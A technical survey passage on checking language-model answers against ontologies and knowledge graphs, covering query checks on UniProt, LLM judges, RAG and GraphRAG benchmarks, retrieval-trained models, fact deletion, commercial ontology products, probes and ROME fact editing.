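| Question | What the model's query asks for | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Flag: a city can't have a birth date | Caught error |
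| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flag: the ontology doesn't declare "population" | False alarm |
| Who founded Dublin? | People whose birthplace is Dublin | Pass: every type fits | Missed error |

The query for a birth date also returns nothing, so even a program without an ontology could have noticed that something was wrong. The query about the founders is more dangerous because it returns a list of real people, with nothing to show that they were only born in Dublin.

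### A reported gain in accuracy

Allemang and Sequeda published a check of this kind, the Ontology-based Query Check, in 2024. It compares the model's query with the ontology and, if they conflict, prompts the model to revise the query. On a benchmark of questions about company data, they reported that this increased accuracy to 72%. Another 8% of the answers were "I don't know", which left 20% wrong. These figures are for models from May 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes for a check to find.

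An accuracy figure also combines the errors that a check helps to correct with the correct answers that it spoils, so the 72% doesn't show how often the check objected to a correct query. To find that out, somebody has to know the right answer to every question and compare the flags with those answers.

### Seven agents and a protein database

Orzechowski and colleagues did this with UniProt, a public knowledge graph about proteins. They gave 210 test questions to seven language models, three times each. Each model worked as an *agent*, meaning it could run queries and look at the results before it answered. Two were commercial (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5) and five were open. The questions came from templates, and each had a matching query that gave the correct answer. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that the checks could test, and about 15.5% of these were wrong.

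The researchers built checks from three kinds of ontology:

- The *curated* ontology is the one that UniProt's maintainers publish, without any changes.
- The *data-derived* ontology is a program's summary of which classes and relations occur together at least five times in the data.
- Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the *model-written* ontologies from such a summary and a sample of the data, for less than a dollar each. For some of them, the researchers *masked* the summary by replacing its names with meaningless ones, so that the model could rely less on its memory of UniProt.

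They registered their main claims before running any test question, along with the statistical tests and the smallest differences that would count. This kept them from choosing the most striking comparison afterwards. The registered claims about checks concern queries with artificial faults, while the results on the agents' own answers are exploratory:

| Check | Catch rate (wrong answers flagged) | False-alarm rate (correct answers flagged) |
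|---|---|---|
| Retry if the query returns nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Masked model-written ontologies | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Ontology-based Query Check, all eight rules | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| Ontology-based Query Check, rules 1 to 6 | 34.8% | 22.1% |
| Validator from SPARQL-LLM | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% |

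A check that flagged answers at random would have equal catch and false-alarm rates. The curated ontology came close to this, with flags that were right only 1.6 percentage points more often than random flags, and the uncertainty range (−2.3 to 6.3) includes zero. With all eight rules, the Ontology-based Query Check flagged nearly everything.

The registered comparisons show the same pattern. The curated ontology flagged correct queries at a rate 8.6 points higher than the data-derived one and 15.7 points higher than the masked ones. The researchers had set five points as the smallest difference that mattered.

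SPARQL-LLM's validator compares each query with a schema taken from the data and returns error messages to the model, usually for up to three rounds. It did slightly worse than random flags, although its developers, Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2025), had found in *SPARQL-LLM* that the system's accuracy fell without it. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that the whole system came first among eight entries in a competition for translating questions into queries.

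The two findings are compatible. Smeros and colleagues' validator also reports syntax errors and failed queries, and it works on a query before the system runs it. Orzechowski and colleagues' agents had already seen their results and could correct such failures themselves. The remaining errors were probably harder for any validator to detect.

### Why correct answers set off the alarm

Two people independently examined 32 false alarms from the curated ontologies of four public graphs and confirmed that all 32 answers were correct. They agreed on the cause in 28 cases. In 17 of these, the query used a term the ontology didn't declare, as with Dublin's population. The other 11 occurred because the closed-world reading treats a missing type as a violation.

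Undeclared terms are common because a database often grows faster than its ontology. Rhea, a knowledge graph of biochemical reactions, uses four relations that its ontology omits, each between 15,032 and 90,295 times. A check that requires declared terms will flag every correct answer that needs one of these relations. Adding this requirement to the UniProt check raised the catch rate from 8.0% to 18.9%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 8.8% to 16.8%.

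Domain and range axioms were less useful, since their flags were right no more often than random flags. The disjointness axioms flagged nothing that another axiom hadn't flagged. In the Dublin example, the check could likewise have flagged the birth date using the domain axiom alone.

UniProt's ontology also contradicts its own data. It declares that the values of a relation called "maximum" are floating-point numbers, but all 139 values are integers. It also allows only one value per subject for five relations, but each of them has two values for some subjects. When the two people agreed on the cause of a false alarm, it was never such a contradiction. But in Monti and colleagues' procedure, these contradictions would make the knowledge base inconsistent before the model had answered anything, so the reasoner would reject every answer.

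Matching a graph's names to the ontology's doesn't necessarily improve the check. On a private graph of nearly a billion triples, 94.2% of the triples used a name that differed from the one in the ontology. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms, the check flagged between 70% and 85% of correct answers, depending on the model, up from between 56% and 73%. Once the check recognised more terms, it could probably apply more of the ontology's unsuitable axioms.

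### Errors that fit the ontology

Suppose a doctor asks how many patients take both aspirin and warfarin, but the model's query counts those who take either. The query violates no axiom, because it still relates patients to drugs and returns a number. A check based only on domains, ranges and classes therefore misses the error, which can be found only by comparing the query with the question.

Orzechowski and colleagues tested such errors by inserting faults into correct queries. The table shows how many of each kind the checks flagged:

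| Fault | Query returns nothing | Curated | Data-derived | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Item of a different type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Different item of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Changed meaning | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A fault changes a query's meaning if, for example, the query returns the largest value instead of the smallest, or counts a patient twice because they have two prescriptions. Checks against the three kinds of ontology in the table caught none of the 245 faults of this kind. Checks against one unmasked model-written ontology caught about a quarter of them, but also flagged 29.4% of correct queries, so some of the catches may have been luck.

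For every kind of artificial fault, checking for an empty result caught more faults than any of these ontologies did, and it never flagged a correct query. But tests with artificial faults overstate the value of this check. The agents' own wrong answers nearly always came with plausible results, and the check caught only 2.5% of them.

The agents' real errors were also mostly errors of meaning. The two people examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged. They agreed that 21 followed a wrong path through the graph, like the query for people born in Dublin, and that 13 had a wrong filter or scope. Almost none would have violated a structural rule, even with a perfect ontology.

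### A language model as judge

A second language model can read the question, so it can detect when "either" has been confused with "both". In the study, a judge model received the question, the query, the results and the answer, and it caught all 41 changes of meaning that the researchers gave it. When each agent's own model judged the agent's real answers, the judges caught 40.3% of the errors, more than twice as many as the curated ontology, with almost the same false-alarm rate.

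But acting on the judge's flags did more harm than good. When the researchers gave the judge's reasons to the agents and let them try again, 40 wrong answers became correct and 83 correct answers became wrong. With the curated ontology's messages, 28 became correct and 5 became wrong. The two checks had flagged about the same number of correct answers, so the difference came from how the agents responded. They abandoned roughly 18% of the correct answers that the judge had flagged, but only about 1% of those that the ontology had flagged. An argument about what the question means may be more likely to change an agent's answer than a message about an undeclared term.

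This makes the judge more suitable for choosing answers for a person to review than for starting automatic retries. About one in three of its flags was right, so a reviewer would read about three flagged answers for each error found. Checking each answer would also require an extra call to a language model, even when the judge passes the answer.

The ontology's specific message was hardly more useful than "Please re-check your answer." After a retry, the accuracy of flagged answers differed by 0.2 points between the two messages (range −3.2 to 3.1). Combining the curated and data-derived checks did not improve detection overall, because it caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

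Weaker models can benefit more from seeing an ontology before they write a query than from having the query checked against one afterwards. Gemma-4-31B answered 15.7% of the UniProt questions correctly without an ontology, and 52.7% with the data-derived ontology in its prompt. Without an ontology in the prompt, a check against the curated ontology and one retry improved its accuracy by only one percentage point. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was already right 95.6% of the time and had little to gain from either method. Using the same ontology for both the prompt and the check makes the check less effective. The share of errors caught by the curated ontology was 14.3 percentage points lower when the agent had seen that ontology than when it had seen the data-derived one, because an agent that follows an ontology is less likely to violate it even when its answer is wrong.

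### What a flag is worth

A user who sees a flag needs to know how likely the answer is to be wrong. That depends on the check and on how often the agent errs. If w is the share of wrong answers, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right, or the precision of a flag, is

precision = c·w / (c·w + f·(1 − w))

For the curated ontology and w = 0.155, this is 0.0293 / (0.0293 + 0.1420), or about 17%. Five of every six flags therefore fell on correct answers. With the same catch and false-alarm rates but a different share of errors, the precision would be:

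| Share of wrong answers | Random flag | Curated | Data-derived | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6% | 11% | 12% |
| 15.5% | 15.5% | 17% | 30% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 53% | 70% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 96% |

In the last row, a random flag would be right 90% of the time, so the curated ontology's 91% is only slightly better than chance. The ratio c/f is a clearer measure of what a check contributes, because a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by this number. The ratio is 1.1 for the curated ontology, 2.3 for the data-derived one and 2.5 for the judge. As models improve and w falls, a check needs a higher ratio to remain useful.

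For comparison, Orzechowski and colleagues cite a Google rule that code-checking tools must keep effective false positives below 10%, because developers stop trusting tools that are often wrong. The curated ontology would reach 90% precision only if about 89% of the answers were wrong. False alarms also waste time and money, since a retry after one of the curated ontology's flags typically used about 66,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and 46 seconds.

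In practice, c and f change with the questions, although the formula assumes they stay the same. On 170 UniProt questions written by people, Sonnet was right only 11.8% of the time. The curated ontology caught 34.3% of its errors and flagged 11.7% of its correct answers, and its flags were right 8.7 points more often than random ones. On similar questions about Rhea, the rates were 41.8% and 41.7%, so the flags carried no information. Anyone using such a check therefore has to measure both rates on their own questions.

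### How far the study's results apply

The registered claims cover one knowledge graph, UniProt, with one set of question templates. In exploratory tests on Rhea, the curated ontology wrongly flagged even more correct answers, while the data-derived one again flagged few. Including the data-derived ontology in the prompt gave an advantage of about 2 points on UniProt, but not on Rhea.

The artificial faults also favour the data-derived ontology. By design, it can't flag any single pattern that occurs at least five times in the data. The researchers also used this ontology's map of the data to choose which items of a different type to swap in, so most of the resulting queries contained combinations absent from the data. When they looked only at swaps between closely related items, the ontology's lead in the catch rate shrank from 22.3 points to 1.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

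The quality of a model-written ontology also depends on the model that writes it. The three ontologies that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from an unmasked summary wrongly flagged 10.3% of correct queries on average. Those that DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B wrote using the same recipe flagged about 60%.

All these rates also depend on correct reference answers. Smeros and colleagues found that 11 of their system's apparent errors were errors in the benchmark. For "Which country has the highest population?", the reference query didn't require the result to be a country and returned an Indian village with a recorded population of 9.2 quintillion. In Orzechowski and colleagues' sample of 64 missed errors, the two people agreed in only one case that the question or its reference answer was at fault.

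### Medicine, engineering and law

An ontology is more reliable as a check when it contains a complete list of permitted values. Clinical codes are an example. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, gave three language models hospital discharge notes with the relevant phrases already marked, and asked for the SNOMED CT code of each phrase. A simple lookup can establish whether a code exists:

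| Model | Codes that don't exist | Existing but wrong codes | Correct codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 41.9% | 38.8% |

The lookup would catch between a fifth and a third of the wrong codes and wouldn't flag any correct one. It needs the right edition, because some of the codes that Born and colleagues counted as invented were out of date or came from another country's edition. The remaining wrong codes, like the query about Dublin's founders, are valid but stand for something else. All the researchers work for a company that sells a competing product, which helped produce the reference codes, so the models are probably somewhat more accurate than the table suggests. The share of nonexistent codes doesn't depend on the reference codes.

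Born and colleagues also had the models choose from five codes that a search program suggested for each phrase. Invented codes almost disappeared, but the models then found and correctly coded only about a quarter of the relevant phrases. Preventing invented codes can thus cause another kind of error that the lookup doesn't detect.

Medical rules can check more than lists can. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) compares a model's summary with the patient's record and applies simple ontology-based rules. These rules flag states that can't occur together and summaries that mention a condition but omit its required consequence. A suitable rule would flag a summary of P's case that lists both drugs but leaves out the bleeding risk, an omission that a claim-by-claim score doesn't detect.

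The people who write such rules can make mistakes. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) includes a medication example with deliberate errors, such as the claim that opioids are not addictive. These errors don't contradict anything else in the knowledge base, so a consistency check misses them. The system therefore uses GPT-4o to evaluate each conclusion, so that a language model checks the ontology instead of the other way round.

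Engineers have used ontology checks mainly while building models and knowledge graphs. In *DTScribe*, Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026) had language models turn documents into formal descriptions of digital twins, which are computer models that exchange live data with a physical system. A reasoner reported errors to the language model, which then repaired the description. Fiter and colleagues recommend at least two rounds of repair, and found that refinement loops helped medium-sized local models produce results comparable to those of larger ones. They advise against using language models as judges when extracting details from the documents.

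The closed-world reading suits this work because the builder decides what a complete record must contain. In *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026), a SHACL check found that the entry for the model AlchemBERT lacked its training dataset. A language model looked up the dataset in the original sources and added it, and the next check passed. *OntoLogX* (2025), which extracts knowledge graphs from computer security logs, returns an empty graph if repeated repairs fail. This keeps invalid statements out of the knowledge base, but it would also discard correct facts if a check raised a false alarm that the model couldn't repair.

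A language model can write the rules, but they need review. In *Automated Validation of Textual Constraints Against AutomationML via LLMs and SHACL* (2025), a model translated written engineering rules into SHACL, and the researchers corrected the result before using it to check a plant design. *PolicyKG* (2026) translates institutional policies, which are closer to law, into SHACL. It describes the earlier argument that SHACL can express obligations, permissions and prohibitions as theoretical and untested. A wrongly translated prohibition would flag lawful conduct or miss violations, so a lawyer would still have to compare each rule with the policy's text.

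## Keeping the knowledge outside the model

A query check starts only after the model has written something. Builders can also decide in advance where an answer's facts should come from, and keep those facts in documents or a knowledge base that people can read and edit. There are three main designs:

- The model reads passages, or pieces of a graph, before it answers.
- The model only writes a query, and the knowledge base supplies the answer.
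- Developers train the model so that facts stay out of its weights, and it looks them up as it writes.

Each design gives the user a record to read, but the answer depends on that record more in some designs than in others.

### Reading passages before answering

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) gives a model relevant text along with the question. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, tested a standard version:

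- A program cuts the documents into chunks of about 256 tokens. An *embedding model* turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
- The embedding model also turns the question into a vector q. The program ranks every chunk vector c by its similarity to q, for which a common measure is the cosine, q·c / (|q| |c|).
- The ten most similar chunks go into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

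Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient can take aspirin with warfarin. One leaflet states that aspirin is an NSAID. Another warns against taking NSAIDs with warfarin but doesn't mention aspirin. If ten other chunks resemble the question more closely, the warning doesn't reach the model.

*GraphRAG* is meant to help with such cases. A language model first extracts names and relations from the chunks, and a program joins them into a graph. A search that starts at "aspirin" can then follow a link to "NSAID" and another to the warning. Han and colleagues compared several versions:

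- Triple search collects the triples around the names in the question, with or without their source text.
- Community search groups closely linked names, and a language model summarises each group. A local search uses the surroundings of the names in the question, and a global search uses only the broadest summaries.
- HippoRAG2 uses the graph only to find original chunks.
- RAPTOR needs no graph of names. It clusters similar chunks, and a language model summarises the clusters and then the summaries.

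The table shows F1 scores for Natural Questions, where most questions need one fact, and for HotpotQA, whose questions need several. For MultiHop-RAG, which also needs several facts per question, it shows the percentage of correct answers. Some MultiHop-RAG questions have no answer in the documents, and the last column shows how often the system identified these questions as unanswerable.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG | Unanswerable questions |
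|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 98.7 |
| Triples with source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 97.3 |
| Communities, local | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Communities, global | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 19.3 |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 85.7 |
| RAPTOR | 60.0 | 61.3 | 68.8 | 90.0 |

Plain RAG did best on questions that needed a single fact, and HippoRAG2 led by about three points on those that needed several. Graphs helped most with questions about time, where plain RAG answered 30.7% correctly and HippoRAG2 49.9%. But every method that beat plain RAG overall was worse at recognising unanswerable questions. Global search was by far the worst at this, probably because a broad summary nearly always contains something that looks relevant. A hospital might reasonably give up three points of accuracy for a system that is better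 at recognising when it can't answer a question.

Triples alone did badly because extraction had lost so much information. Only about 66% of the answers to the HotpotQA questions appeared in the graph. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) also found that keeping the original text was crucial for specific questions, although the graph methods usually beat plain RAG in its tests.

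Han and colleagues' main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, so a stronger model might gain less from a graph. The tests may also have been too easy to show what graphs can do. In *When to use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that a typical "multi-step" question asks who founded a company and where that person was born, which takes only two lookups. Explaining why the company failed in a particular market would mean connecting financial reports, competitors and regulations. They built a harder benchmark from medical guidelines and old novels.

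Graphs also cost more, because a language model has to process every chunk of text before anyone asks a question. A million tokens of leaflets make about 3,900 chunks. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which graph retrieval improved multi-step reasoning by 4.5% but was 2.3 times slower on average. *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026) introduces EffiRAG, which saves money by processing each chunk once and leaving out the community summaries. Its developers report that judges preferred its answers to those of LightRAG, a more expensive graph system. Such preferences may be unreliable if the judge is a language model, because Han and colleagues found that a model's choice between two summaries can depend heavily on which comes first.

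If a model answers from community summaries, a person checking its citations first reaches text that another language model wrote. HippoRAG2 and EffiRAG instead use the graph to find original passages, so a pharmacist can go straight to the leaflet.

A builder can also paste a whole ontology into the prompt. In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues did this with a teaching ontology about pizza and 51 questions. They scored each answer by how similar its vector was to a reference answer's vector, with 100 as a perfect match. With the ontology in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 45.7 to 60.3 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 46.4 to 55.2, but Llama's score fell to 39.7 when the same axioms came in a different notation. On questions that combine several conditions, like the rule about P, Llama's score fell from 46.2 to 36.0 even with the better notation. The scores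 are only a rough guide to accuracy, since "P can take aspirin" and "P can't take aspirin" would probably have similar vectors.

### Letting the knowledge base answer

In the second design, the model turns the doctor's question about P into a query such as this one, in which "a" is SPARQL's abbreviation for "is a":

ASK { P a AtBleedingRisk }

If a reasoner has added its conclusions to the knowledge base, the query returns "true", and the reasoner can justify the conclusion with P's six statements. If an editor deletes the axiom that aspirin is an NSAID and the reasoner runs again, the same query returns "false". The model's memory of aspirin has no effect on either result.

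The model still writes the query, and the tests on UniProt showed that it can write a valid one that means something other than the question. The "false" means only that the query found no match, so it should be reported as "no recorded risk" rather than "P is safe".

Many systems pass the query's result back to the model, which writes a reply in ordinary language and can add information from its training. If the query returns "false", the model might add that aspirin and warfarin are a dangerous combination. The advice would help P, but the doctor could wrongly think that it came from the knowledge base. Showing the query and its result next to the reply lets the doctor see what the knowledge base actually returned.

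### Training a model to look facts up

The third design changes the model itself. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, start from sentences such as "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio". That people are born at some time and place is useful for understanding many sentences, while Napoleon's date and town are useful in few. The researchers wanted the weights to hold only the general part:

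- GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model learned from these examples and marked the facts in a Wikipedia collection of about three billion tokens, which gave 54.6 million triples.
- A program inserted a lookup into the text before each marked value, for example a request for Napoleon's date of birth.
- The new model learned to predict this text, but training ignored its predictions of the values.

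If x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of a text and M is the set of positions that hold looked-up values, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all t not in M

The model therefore learns when to write a lookup and how to continue after it, but training does not reward it for memorising "1769". When the finished model writes a lookup, a program finds the best-matching entry in the database and inserts its value into the text.

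The largest model has 382 million parameters. Its FActScore on biographies was 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for a twin trained in the usual way and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. With the database switched off, the score fell to 12.8%, so the facts that made the difference evidently came from the database.

In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the triples with short pieces of text, each linked to its source document. Their best model, with 360 million parameters, scored 21.7 with its store and 0.5 without it on SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions. They point out that the higher score beats Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but SimpleQA's designers meant it to measure knowledge held in a model's parameters, so the comparison is probably between a model with a huge store and one that had to answer from memory.

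Feldman and colleagues' newer model is more accurate than Zhao and colleagues', but its searches are harder to inspect. Zhao and colleagues' model writes its lookups in plain words, while the newer one searches with a vector from its internal state, which nobody can read. When the search returns the wrong text, as it did in most of the errors Feldman and colleagues examined, the log shows the retrieved text but no readable query.

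Either model would begin P's case by looking up aspirin's class. Zhao and colleagues store only single facts about named things, so their database would not include the rule about NSAIDs and warfarin, and the model would have to learn it in its weights.

### Training on text without names

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep facts out of a model by hiding who or what they are about. Before training, a program replaces the names of people, places, organisations and events with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model can still learn how sentences and arguments work. The program missed an estimated 13% of names.

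The researchers trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the text without names. They then fine-tuned both for each test. These are the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter pair:

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, from memory | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| LAMA, with the facts in the prompt | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| Natural Questions, with search results | 35.7% | 44.9% |
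| TriviaQA, with search results | 52.8% | 63.4% |

The first two rows are for models trained on 20 billion tokens and the last two for models trained on 10 billion. On FEVER, which tests whether evidence supports a claim, the gain with search results was smaller, from 79.6% to 84.2%.

The low score from memory is less informative than it looks, because the method also replaces the names in the questions. No model could complete "PERSON1 was born in ___", whatever its weights contained. The gains when the prompt includes text are better evidence that the training changed the model's behaviour, although all these models are very small by current standards.

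The method would do little to keep P outside the model. "Aspirin" is an ordinary noun, so it would probably stay in the training text, and the model could learn that aspirin is an NSAID, just as any other model could.

### Deleting a fact from the store

If facts are stored outside the model, deleting one should remove it from the answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a benchmark about fictional authors by deleting the facts about some of them from the database. By the benchmark's statistical test, the model then behaved like one that had never received those facts, and it lost none of its other abilities. Methods that remove facts by further training usually damage related knowledge.

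Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, ran a stricter test on the same kind of model, again with 382 million parameters. For each fact, they compared the answer with the database intact, the answer after deletion, and the answer after deletion with retrieval switched off. The last condition is meant to isolate the model's memory. They used the original database and small ones with specific difficulties, and asked about every fact in six ways:

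| Database | Correct when intact | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46% | 1% |
| One plain entry per fact | 33% | 3% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | 33% | 6% |
| Similar entries with different answers | 46% | 7% |
| Other entries with the same answer | 33% | 14% |

With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of 12,228 tests. The correct answers it still gave after deletion came from similar entries. For example, after the researchers deleted "United States, capital, Washington, D.C.", the search found "Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C." and the model answered correctly. In the last row, Raeesi and Roed report the remaining 14% accuracy as a share of all questions. The model had answered only 33% correctly before the deletion, so it kept roughly two fifths of its accuracy.

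This is partly due to the system's settings, which made the program return the most similar entry even when none was similar enough to the lookup. Returning nothing in those cases would probably have let fewer deleted facts through.

The 0.11% may also understate what the weights contain. With retrieval off, the model still wrote its lookups and received "unknown", and a model trained to copy what it receives is unlikely to answer from memory. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the database and had the model complete sentences with a missing fact, it still got 38.5% right, compared with 58.1% with the database. Some of those answers were easy guesses, but probably not all. Raeesi and Roed's result is therefore good evidence that the system as a whole stops giving the deleted answer, but weaker evidence that the model never learned it.

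An editor who wants to remove "aspirin, is a, NSAID" faces the same difficulty, because an entry for "low-dose aspirin" or "acetylsalicylic acid" could bring the fact back. In an ontology, a reasoner can compute all the justifications, so the editor can find every set of statements that implies the fact. A similarity search doesn't produce such a list, so the editor has to keep deleting entries and searching again.

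### When memory and the retrieved text disagree

Ordinary RAG leaves the model's memory in place, so the model can still give an answer after every document that supports it has been deleted. An observer can tell whether the model follows its memory or the documents only when the two conflict.

In Afendulev and colleagues' experiment about France's capital, the models followed the false document, but they had instructions to do so. It is still unknown whether they would do the same without the instruction, or with a false statement about a drug.

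A model can also answer from memory when the retrieved text lacks an answer. Cohen and colleagues gave their models a search tool and told them to answer only from the evidence it returned, or decline. On Natural Questions, 21.5% of the ordinary model's answers had no support in the evidence, compared with 13.2% for the knowledgeless model.

Which behaviour is better depends on the documents. A model that always follows the text will repeat a misprint in a leaflet, while one that sometimes departs from the text might protect P from the error. But the second model's answers can't be predicted from the documents, so an auditor who has approved every leaflet still doesn't know what answers patients will get.

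A passage that a model cites may not fully support its claim, as was true of most of Claude Opus 5's quotations from medical guidelines. Even if the passage does support the claim, it may not be what led the model to make it.

A person can find out that a passage doesn't support an answer by reading the passage, but to test whether the passage caused the answer, someone has to change it and ask the model again. Models trained to look facts up make this easier, because the program inserts the retrieved value directly into the text and can log its source.

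### What companies sell as ontologies

Several companies now sell "ontologies" that are meant to connect language models to company data. Isshiki (一色) describes the problem with an example. A manager asks for last month's sales, and the model writes a query that runs without errors but includes cancelled orders, which the company's own rules exclude. The products record such rules in different ways:

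| Product | What it records | How people control it |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir Ontology | Objects, their links, and actions such as cancelling an order | Permissions and conditions on each action; a person can confirm changes, or let well-tested ones run alone |
| Snowflake Business Ontology | Approved meanings of business terms | Approved definitions override those that a separate component infers |
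| Databricks Genie Ontology | Definitions that people maintain, plus knowledge extracted automatically | The system weighs sources by reliability and age; people don't approve every item |
| NVIDIA Auto-Ontology | Meanings extracted from data on any platform | Depends on the system that uses it |
| Microsoft Fabric IQ ontology (preview) | Types, relations, metrics and rules in ordinary language | The ontology does not enforce the rules |

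The last row shows an important difference in how the products handle rules. In Microsoft's product, a company can write a rule that nobody may cancel an order after it ships, and an AI agent will receive the rule as text. The agent may not obey it, and Isshiki advises developers to also check the condition in the order system. In Palantir's product, the conditions are part of the action itself, so software can block a forbidden cancellation whatever the model writes.

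Isshiki's comparison is based on the companies' announcements and documentation, and includes no independent measurements of accuracy. An auditor can use Snowflake's approvals to see which meaning of "sales" people agreed on, but not whether a particular answer used it. A customer can test this by changing the definition in a trial copy to include cancelled orders and asking for last month's sales again. If the knowledge was extracted automatically, the customer should also ask to see the source of each definition, because people may not have reviewed it.

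### The case for documents and tools alone

If a model receives a rule only as text, the rule could just as well come from an ordinary document. Sceptics can go further and argue that a capable model needs only good documents and tools to search them, and that a formal ontology is an unnecessary expense.

Han and colleagues' results give them some support. Plain RAG beat every graph method on questions about single facts and came within about three points of the best method on the other questions, without needing a graph. The strongest evidence for their view is from the UniProt study, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 did very well with no ontology in its prompt, while the weaker Gemma model improved a great deal when given one. This suggests that ontologies become less necessary as models improve.

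But Sonnet did far worse on questions people had written than on those built from templates. It also used a knowledge graph that experts had spent years building, so the result shows only that a strong model can use such a graph without a description of it.

The sceptics' case is also mainly about accuracy. If the leaflet's publisher withdraws the sentence about aspirin, a hospital with stored justifications can list every patient whose warning depended on it. A hospital that relied on documents and a language model can correct the leaflet quickly, but to find the affected patients it has to ask the model about every patient again.

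## Reading facts inside a model and tracing them to training text

People with access to a model can look for the facts that stay in its weights. They mostly study its *activations*, the numbers the model computes at each layer while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every question, the activations change with every word, so a search of them can reveal only what a particular text triggers. No search so far produces a complete list of a model's facts.

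### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for NSAIDs, they run sentences about many drugs through the model, record the activation vector h at one layer for each, and label each sentence according to whether its drug is an NSAID. Training then finds a vector w and a number b such that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for the NSAIDs and close to 0 for the other drugs. If this also works for drugs that were not in the training set, the activations contain information about the class.

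Dies and colleagues used probes with three outputs (true, false and neither) to measure how stable models' beliefs are. Statements that were unusually stable or fragile for their probability in one model tended to be so in others, with a positive correlation in 99.0% of comparisons between pairs of models. The researchers note that they tested all the models with the same statements and kind of probe, so the similarity may come partly from the method.

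A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Aspirin and ibuprofen appear in similar texts, so a probe could separate them from antibiotics even if the model warns P only because it memorised a sentence about aspirin and warfarin.

*Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that information in Pythia, a family of open models, becomes readable before it has any causal effect. The researchers tested for an effect by adding a vector to the activations at a single place. They chose this simple edit on purpose, and they argue that it wasn't too weak because making it stronger had no more effect. They don't claim that changes to the weights, or trained changes spread over many places, would also fail. A replication on another family, OLMo-2, covered only two model sizes, and by the researchers' own rules it could count as at most weak support.

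### Finding and changing a stored fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced *causal tracing*, which looks for the activations that matter for one fact. It compares three runs of the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___":

- In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all the activations.
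- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the layers' feed-forward parts, which process each position in the text separately.

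Meng and colleagues concluded that these parts work like a lookup table. A vector k stands for the subject, and a weight matrix W turns it into a vector that contains facts about the subject. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), computes the vector k* for "Space Needle" and searches for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here C summarises the vectors that the layer receives for ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to the difference between v* and the old result Wk*. The new matrix maps k* exactly to v* and changes other stored facts as little as possible.

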